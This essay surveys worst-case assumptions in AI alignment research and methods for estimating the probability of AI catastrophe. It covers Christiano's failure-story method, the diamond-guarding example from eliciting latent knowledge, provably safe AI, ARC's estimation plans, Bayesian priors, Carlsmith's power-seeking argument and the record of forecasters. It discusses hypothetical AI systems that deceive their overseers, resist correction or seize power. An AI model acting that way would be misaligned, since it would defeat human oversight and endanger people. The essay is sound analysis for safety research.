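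One reason for assuming the worst in Shlegeris's essay, contributed by Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans are generally too optimistic. A record of accurate plans in similar projects would rebut this. Where it holds, it justifies shifting an estimate by roughly as much as past plans have missed, which is usually a much smaller shift than assuming the worst.

### Reasons to work on the bad cases

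Cryptographers can assume that an eavesdropper reads every message without believing that somebody is always listening. They do this because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also keep them private when nobody is listening. Alignment researchers do something similar when they assume that they will have no tools for seeing inside a model. Shlegeris says they may well expect to have such tools, but want a method that doesn't rely on them.

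A relevant objection to a worst-case assumption would be that it makes the problem impossible, or that the resulting solution is too burdensome for people who only ever face the easier cases. Objecting that the assumption is unrealistic misunderstands its purpose.

The remaining reason concerns where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on how much progress researchers have made relative to the difficulty of the problem:

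P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

The slope of this curve is P(success) × (1 − P(success)). It is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1% or 99%, so a little extra progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. This implies that people should work on scenarios that are worse than expected if they think disaster is unlikely, or better than expected if they think it is likely. Aaronson and Barak reasoned similarly when they suggested setting aside the scenario in which ordinary regulation could do little.

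This is an expected-utility argument, even when it recommends working on a grim scenario. A different probability of disaster can reverse the advice. The probability of the scenario itself also matters. A scenario in which disaster is as likely as not may deserve little effort if there is only a one in a thousand chance that the scenario is true.

### Christiano's research method

Christiano assumes the worst mainly for the sake of generality. In *My research methodology*, he says he wants to prevent "egregious misalignment", in which AI systems strategically deceive people and resist correction. Most ways of preventing it depend on what neural networks learn, and nobody knows what future systems will learn. He therefore looks for a training method that would work whatever they learn, and that developers could use without falling behind their competitors.

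He proposes an algorithm, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces a treacherous system. In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), he explained that he usually sketches a program that a neural network might learn, a simple world in which that program would do well, and an assumption about training that fits what people already know. He reduces the story to its simplest parts and designs an algorithm that handles it. Then he looks for another story in which the new algorithm fails.

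Christiano fills in a story's details and discards the story if they contradict each other or something he knows about the world. He doesn't estimate how likely the story is. In one story, an AI system predicted events by simulating them atom by atom. Christiano realized that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model, built from concepts that people don't share, the algorithm faced the same difficulty again, so he had to go back to working on it.

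A commenter pointed out that computer scientists use this kind of loop to solve problems of the form

there is an algorithm A such that, for every world W, A is safe in W.

The designer keeps a short list of worlds where earlier algorithms failed, instead of considering every world at once, and finds an algorithm that is safe in all the worlds on the list. The designer then searches for a world where that algorithm fails. If they find one, they add it to the list and repeat the process. If none exists, the problem is solved.

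In Christiano's version, nobody can establish that no plausible failure story exists. He expects at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find one, not a literal proof of safety. But SIDH, the key-exchange method behind SIKE, had withstood eleven years of attempts to break it when Castryck and Decru succeeded.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show, so it may know of tampering that the owners can't see. The problem is to train it to answer questions about such tampering honestly. One proposal was to train it on easy cases in which people know the right answers. They objected that this might instead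 produce a system that says whatever a human observer would believe. That system and an honest one would give the same answers in the easy cases, and they couldn't tell which one training would produce.

That was enough for them to keep looking. Their example assumed that the system reasons in a particular, simplified way. They agreed that a real system would be messier, but held that a training strategy must not fail in such a case "regardless of how likely that is". *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of prizes for solutions, called the problem "unsolved in the worst case". This was not a forecast of disaster, and the announcement added that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

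Christiano was more optimistic than his method might suggest. He told a more pessimistic critic that he thought it much more likely that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely. He also estimated that he had a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story. He considered that high enough to make the method worth his time, although he uses no probabilities within the method.

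Whether an algorithm passes depends on which stories of failure count as "plausible". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that he could always tell a story in which the designers overlook some circumstance and the system has learned a rule that fails in it. Christiano answered that a story has to explain why that failure would kill people, but he agreed that deciding when it has enough detail takes judgement. A computer scientist studying the worst case for a network algorithm can write down the exact network, but Christiano acknowledges that nobody can write down a whole world, so two researchers may disagree about whether an algorithm has passed.

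Christiano hopes the problem will become more precise with time, as it did in cryptography, where people began with stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later arrived at exact definitions. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why the history of cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks that a security proof leaves open, and that the trouble is mostly that people don't prioritize them.

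Christiano thinks one can hope to avoid only a few kinds of failure in the worst case, those clearly different from what the designer wants. Engineers don't design bridges to survive every conceivable load, and if someone asked him whether a bridge should stand even in the worst case, he wrote, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" But he thinks deliberate treachery is one of the failures that might be avoided, and compares it to a malicious compressed file that, when opened, makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Careful programmers should be able to prevent this however compression works.

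This reply explains why he thinks the project is possible, but he acknowledges that it rests on intuition. A programmer can also state exactly what the file must not do, whereas nobody has defined deception by an AI system that exactly.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more formal approach, in which developers of powerful AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees as a matter of engineering practice. It notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

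They don't think testing alone can provide such guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (Even this is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time.) The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

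The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof isn't possible, it may produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For a delivery drone, the world model might cover the motors, the wind and nearby buildings, and the specification might limit the chance of a collision to one in a million per flight.

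The proposal combines worst-case reasoning with probability. Designers can assign probabilities to things they understand statistically, such as gusts of wind. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest specifying a set of things that each person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the system against all of them.

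Each component is difficult to build. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but it is unclear how to state formally that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The verifier's task is more manageable, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Thoughts on AI safety*, a 2023 essay by a computer scientist, gives the example of reviewers who check the papers of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. But it adds that researchers had no reliable way to reduce the error rate of learned systems to zero through more checking, as theorists can often do for ordinary computations.

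A correct proof can still fail in practice if its model of the world is wrong. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with computer memory. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram, which assumes ideal transistors, that a program can't alter a certain memory cell. But in a real chip, rapid changes to the neighbouring cells can alter that cell through electrical interference.

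Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of no failure is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. A system that takes one step per second takes a million steps in less than twelve days.

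Someone also has to estimate ε, which raises the same problem as estimating the chance that a cryptographer's assumptions are false. An engineer who had never heard of electrical disturbance between memory cells would have set ε too low. The estimate is even harder to make for a hostile system. Errors that are rare in ordinary operation may be common among the actions such a system chooses, because an action wrongly predicted to be safe would be allowed through.

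*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites recent work that measured how far a learned model departs from its environment. Such measurements could give ε some empirical basis, at least in environments like those studied.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models are possible. This doesn't show that people could understand such a model. A safety proof also has to cover everything the system might do, while a planner needs to be right only about the plan it picks. Their best reply is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then challenge those assumptions,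 but calling the system's safety "guaranteed" still overstates what the proof can show.

Yudkowsky and Soares are making a prediction, so they can't defend it by pointing out that pessimistic assumptions are useful in research. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, rather than arguing from a small danger that is hard to rule out. They approve of society taking justified risks and don't ask for proof of safety.

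### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC now hopes to analyse a model's internal structure to estimate the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The ARC researcher who wrote the piece stresses that he speaks only for himself.

Testers usually estimate a failure rate by sampling. If a model gets through a million random tests without a catastrophe, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million. That bound is far too weak for a model that will run billions of times. It also holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which a deceptive model might not.

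ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of the term, but he gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, to estimate what fraction have an even number of prime factors. If 530 do, the sampling estimate for the whole range is 53%. A mechanistic estimator might instead presume that even and odd are equally common, and that the result for one number gives no information about the others. It would then use the actual results for the 1,000 numbers checked and assume 50% for the rest, which gives an estimate of 50.000003%.

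This presumption could be badly wrong. ARC's working hypothesis is that whenever such a presumption fails, it fails for a structural reason that someone could in principle identify and give to the estimator.

ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. But its accuracy is an average over networks with random internal settings, and trained networks are far from random. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. A network that is very unusual among random ones might be typical of the networks that share its recorded structure. The researcher describes this as trying to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. Watching the training matters because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour.

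In 2021, Christiano and colleagues would reject a training strategy if they could conceive of one way it might fail, however improbable. The newer plan accepts some probability of failure and tries to measure it. But ARC still wants an estimate that holds even if training has produced a model that deceives people, so it doesn't trust samples of the model's behaviour. It is willing to use samples to learn what users will ask, because nothing has optimized the outside world to deceive the model's designers. This matches Shlegeris's distinction between an adversary and a process that isn't trying to do harm, and it lets ARC allow for a deceptive model while using ordinary statistics for its users in the same calculation.

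Much of the plan is still a hope. The researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time recently on defining good behaviour, although nobody can estimate how often a model behaves catastrophically without deciding what counts as catastrophic.

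Even a perfect estimator would give only the model's failure rate on a given distribution of inputs. If people start using the model differently, or an attacker chooses the inputs, the true failure rate could be much higher than the estimate.

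## The case for a single probability, and where the prior would come from

Someone has to supply the distribution of inputs that such an estimator needs, and for the distant future there may be no data to base it on. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think a rational person can always supply one, because such a person has some degree of belief in every claim, including claims about the year 2100.

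### Bets and preferences

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the best-known argument for this view in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that a technology is dangerous and 0.6 that it is harmless. If her credences guide her bets, she will pay up to £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the technology is dangerous, and the same for a ticket that pays £100 if it is harmless. A bookmaker sells her both for £120. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses £20 either way. If her credences were instead 0.3 and 0.5, she would sell both tickets for £80 and then have to pay out £100.

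A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It is a theorem that a person is open to one if and only if their credences break the rules of probability.

The argument assumes that she has a single price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell it. Suppose instead that she buys the "dangerous" ticket only at £20 or less and sells it only at £60 or more, and that her limits for the "harmless" ticket are £40 and £80. The bookmaker can't make her lose for certain, because she turns down most of the bets. So the argument shows that anyone with exact credences should make them consistent, but not that everyone should have exact credences.

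Many people may not have a settled credence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute asked 912 American graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

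Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts from preferences between acts instead of betting prices. His completeness axiom requires that, for any two acts, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two safeguards would have identical results whenever a technology is harmless, a choice between them should depend only on how they perform if it is dangerous. Savage's other axioms include transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). He proved that a person who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities.

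A lottery with 1,000 tickets shows how preferences can reveal a probability. Someone is offered a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the technology turns out to be dangerous, and the other pays if one of the first 190 tickets wins. If she prefers to bet on danger, but switches to the lottery when the bet covers the first 210 tickets, her probability of danger lies between 0.19 and 0.21. A lottery with more tickets would allow a narrower range.

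This procedure works only if she has an answer for every number of tickets, as completeness requires. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. It is hard to see what is irrational about having no preference between a bet on the political system of 2100 and a bet on 190 lottery tickets. A defender can answer that people have to choose anyway, and that someone who always chooses consistently will act as if she had a probability. But she could be consistent in many ways, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. The sure-thing principle has critics too, because many people prefer bets with known odds, and this preference can violate it.

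Someone who accepts both arguments has learned only that her credences should be coherent. A credence of 0.01 in danger and 0.99 in harmlessness is coherent, and so is the reverse. In the release decision from the first section, the first pair of credences favours immediate release and the second favours abandonment.

### Treating the possibilities alike

The oldest way to choose a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. For the release decision, it gives 0.5 to "harmless" and 0.5 to "dangerous". But if an analyst divides danger into accidents and deliberate misuse, there are three possibilities, and the principle gives danger a probability of two thirds.

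The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose an event will happen between 10 and 100 years from now, and nobody knows anything else about its timing. The chance that it happens within 20 years depends on what one treats as equally likely.

| Treated as equally likely | Calculation | Chance within 20 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date | (20 − 10) / (100 − 10) | 11% | 55 years |
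| Every rate (one over the waiting time) | (1/10 − 1/20) / (1/10 − 1/100) | 56% | 18 years |
| Every value of the logarithm of the waiting time | log(20/10) / log(100/10) | 30% | 32 years |

Each of these choices has some justification. Spreading probability evenly over dates seems natural to someone thinking about when a project will finish. Someone who thinks of the project as a fixed amount of work done at an unknown speed has just as much reason to spread probability evenly over speeds.

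Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in 1889. He asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. In Bas van Fraassen's version, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The chance that an edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

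The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that a well-posed problem often contains symmetries that determine the answer. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them, and Jaynes showed that only 1/2 meets this condition. A similar argument favours spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of a waiting time. The logarithm of the rate is minus the logarithm of the waiting time, so this also spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate.

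This settles the choice between dates and rates, but the answer still depends on the limits, which aren't given for real events. If the event could take up to 1,000 years instead of 100, the logarithmic answer falls from 30% to 15%.

Some people respond to ignorance by avoiding very low probabilities. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because he thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't happen. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

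### Counting similar cases

A prior can also come from a reference class, meaning a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after a run of such cases. If s of n past trials succeeded, his rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession applies the principle of indifference to the underlying success rate, treating every value as equally likely before the trials begin, and then updates on the results. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

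Tom Davidson adapted this rule in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to estimate when people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any mental task a human can. The attempt began in earnest in 1956. With each year as a trial, Laplace's rule would have given it a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd. Counting each month as a trial instead raises that chance to 12/13, or 92%.

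Davidson replaced Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with a smaller one, 1/m, so that the chance after n failures is 1/(m + n). He chose m by looking at how often people had succeeded at comparable goals, such as building an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was pursuing, or resolving a famous mathematical conjecture. The next table applies the formula to 64 years without success, from 1957 to 2020.

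| Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

The record of failure is the same in every row, but it lowers a starting chance of 1/2 to 1/66 for the next year, and a starting chance of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,064. Davidson's central choice of starting chance, with calendar years as trials, was 1/300. He also tried counting research effort or computing power as trials, which gave higher answers because both had been growing quickly. Overall he settled on about 8%, and thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%. He left out evidence about how close AI researchers seemed to be, because he meant the result as a prior that such evidence could then change.

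Even a large class of well-documented cases may not support a reliable estimate for much more extreme events. titotal describes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls closely follow a power law. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so if the curve bends slightly downward, the estimate could be a thousand times too high. The slope also changed considerably over the 50 years, and a list of past attacks cannot show what a new weapon would do.

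### Favouring simple hypotheses

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that needs no reference class. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out a sequence of observations, and gave a program of L bits a weight of

2^(−L).

Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to write has about a thousandth of the weight. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the sequence. To predict the next observation, one takes all the programs that match the observations so far and compares the total weight of those that produce each possible continuation. This is a mathematical form of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

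Solomonoff proved a limit on his method's total error. Suppose that some program of K bits computes the true probabilities of each new observation. Over an unlimited series of yes-or-no predictions, the expected sum of the method's squared errors is then at most about 0.35 × K, or about 350 for a 1,000-bit program. The method must therefore become accurate eventually, but it could get several hundred predictions badly wrong first, and a prediction about one event in 2100 could be among them.

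The prior also depends on the machine that runs the programs, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by first running a translator, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. A 100-bit translator is tiny by software standards, but it allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A long enough series of observations would overcome this difference, but with little evidence, a person who wanted a particular answer could pick a machine that favours it.

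Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. That would require knowing which programs eventually print the observations and which run forever without printing them, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. One can estimate the prior by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but can never know how close the estimate is. The prior can still serve as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and it gives a reason to distrust complicated stories about the future.

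### Multiplying the steps

Analysts more often break a complicated future into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) for the danger that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

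| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
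| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". With low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022, a year after he first released the report, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

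The multiplication is correct as long as each credence takes the earlier premises into account, which people find hard. titotal cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by multiplying a 50% chance at each of six stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later agreed that 2% had been far too low.

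People may also be reluctant to give any premise more than about 90%. Ten premises at 90% give a total of only 35%, even if each premise is in fact nearly certain. Carlsmith acknowledged this and tried a version with three premises, which also gave about 5%, although he had adjusted his numbers to be consistent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and thought even this was probably too low.

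Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound because his premises leave out some routes to disaster. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that the report is framed around what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. Eli suspects that this framing leads people to give lower estimates. Carlsmith rewrote the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got a 95% chance of success, but he again made the numbers agree with his earlier ones.

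Carlsmith's method replaces one uncertain number with six. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates studied the effect of uncertainty about all six. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a similar chain of six questions, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean calculated from the odds.

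A chain of two steps shows why the results are so lopsided. Suppose the steps are independent and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the 81% raises the mean to 25%. Someone who doesn't know which of the four cases is real should therefore pay up to £25 for a ticket that pays £100 if disaster happens.

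Expected utility therefore uses the mean, and uncertainty about independent steps doesn't lower the mean, which in the example is still 50% × 50%. The mean of Bates's 5,000 results was nearly 10%, about six times the headline figure. (The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the survey answers using their odds, which gives more weight to answers close to 0% or 100%.) Bates considers the whole distribution more important than any average. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which.

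Mixing different people's answers causes another problem. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 74%, which average 37%. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives a mean of only 2%, since most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's low numbers. Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to correlations between a person's answers. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers instead, the mean was about 17%.

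### The cost of the calculation

Even a person with a prior for everything might be unable to work out what it implies. In *Longtermism and computational complexity*, David Kinney makes this argument against longtermists, who think people should give great weight to effects on the far future. He represents a person's theory of the world as a belief network, a diagram in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims linked to it. A network of 50 yes-or-no claims has about 10¹⁵ combinations of answers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that deciding whether a given claim in a belief network has any chance of being true is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no method can do this efficiently for every network.

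One can approximate the probability of a catastrophe by simulating a network many times and counting how often the catastrophe happens. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that this works efficiently when there is no evidence to take into account. They also proved that once there is evidence, no efficient method can approximate the probability for every network, unless an unlikely conjecture in complexity theory holds. The simplest way to include evidence is to discard every simulation that disagrees with it, but if there are 30 observations and each independently matches half of the simulations, only about one run in a billion remains.

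Small risks need precise estimates, which take a lot of computation even where simulation works, because the number of simulations needed grows with the square of the precision. In Kinney's example, an estimate within 5 percentage points takes one minute, and one within 0.01 percentage points takes 174 days.

But Cooper's result is a worst-case result, and the simplex method shows that such results can be misleading. A person has to do the calculation only for the network that represents her own beliefs. If each claim in it depends on few others, efficient methods may exist. Kinney replies that there is no particular reason to expect a claim about a catastrophe to be in a part of the network where the calculation is easy. In his answers to commenters, he accepts that someone could design a simple network that includes an AI catastrophe, but doubts that its probabilities would be justified.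 He is more willing to trust models of climate change or elections, because data support them and people understand the processes involved.

Forecasters also make predictions without solving the whole network. To estimate whether a president will still be in office in five years, a forecaster can start with how long similar leaders have lasted and adjust for the circumstances. Kinney suspects that good forecasters run something like a rough simulation in their heads. This reply works best for questions with many precedents. For an unprecedented event, a heuristic may give a quick answer, but there is no record for judging whether that answer is good.

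The same limits apply to the bookmaker in the Dutch book argument. A person's credences may be inconsistent in ways that nobody could detect in a reasonable time, and Scott Garrabrant and colleagues have developed a theory in which only detectable inconsistencies count against a reasoner. Kinney admires the theory but worries that it permits too much. If nobody can work out whether a catastrophe is possible according to a person's beliefs, that person may give it either zero or a positive probability, and these may lead to completely different decisions.

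### When evidence outweighs the prior

Priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In the safety trial from the first section, a harmless technology passes nine times in ten and a dangerous one half the time, so each pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After ten independent passes, the person who began with a 20% credence in danger is at 0.07% and the person who began with 50% is at 0.28%, which for most purposes is agreement.

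This requires both people to have given the truth some probability at the start, because no evidence can raise a credence of zero. They must also agree about how likely each result is under each hypothesis, and the hypotheses must predict different results. After ten passes, the second person still thinks danger is four times as likely as the first does. Further passes will shrink both probabilities but leave that ratio almost unchanged, which could matter if the possible harm is enormous.

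A single distant event may never provide such a series. Its outcome is one observation, and it comes after everyone has had to decide. Earlier observations help only if they are more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If a technology would behave identically until 2090 whether or not it becomes dangerous in 2100, sixty years of safe operation before 2090 should not change anyone's credences.

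Waiting to see whether the event happens narrows the disagreement between the priors slowly. In the example of an event between 10 and 100 years away, the three priors gave chances of 11%, 56% and 30% for the decade after year 10. If 50 years pass without the event, they give 20%, 33% and 26% for the next decade. Evidence from related cases, such as the history of earlier technologies or a forecaster's record on other questions, can be available sooner, but someone has to judge how closely those cases resemble this one.

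## How well long-range forecasts have done

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

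If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Forecasters can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. They therefore get the best average score by giving their honest estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The second term also shows why Brier scores reveal little about how well people forecast rare events. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01 to the average score, while forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.000081, even though that forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

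It takes hundreds of resolved forecasts to tell whether 0.1% or 1% was the better estimate, and nobody will ever have that many for human extinction. Suppose one person gives 0.1% to each of a long list of unrelated disasters and another gives 1%. If none of the first 100 happens, the second person may still be right, because 1% risks would produce that result 37% of the time. That figure falls to 5% only after about 300 cases without a disaster. A single disaster among the 300 wouldn't refute the first person either, since 0.1% risks would produce at least one 26% of the time.

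An alternative, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9 and a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, while their Brier scores are almost equal at 0.998 and 0.980. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend logarithmic scoring for cataclysms because it penalizes people who dismiss them. It still can't distinguish the two forecasters without a disaster or a very long list of cases.

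Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody when to take an umbrella. Statisticians therefore split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, and it is zero for someone who always says 30%. Badly calibrated forecasts can still carry information. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain before every wet day and 90% before every dry one would have terrible calibration but perfect resolution, and anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and use them.

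### A few years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists for political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the questions looked one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better in their own fields than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

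Journalists often made the study's results sound worse than they were. Tetlock and colleagues say the study didn't show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. But the main study provided no direct evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project ran tournaments on geopolitical questions and studied what the best forecasters had in common. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters scored higher than the others on intelligence and political knowledge, and were more open-minded. They benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and they spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Frequent updating helps with a question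 that closes in six months, but it can't help someone who has to make a decision about 2100 today, because the updates would come after the decision.

One-year forecasts of AI progress have also done fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and fairly close for two others. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low for a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. Epoch's analyst suggests that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

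### Twenty-five years ahead

In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises and found it hard to learn much from them about accuracy over long horizons. Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark as right or wrong, and the data needed to check even precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to calculate Brier scores. Most exercises also offered no simple baseline for comparison, so even a correct forecast may have been an easy one.

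One of his examples is a 1980 projection that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the projection missed by more than 200 million people. Someone who expected no growth would have missed by 2 billion. Judging whether the demographers showed any skill would also require comparing their projection with one that simply continued the 1975 growth rate.

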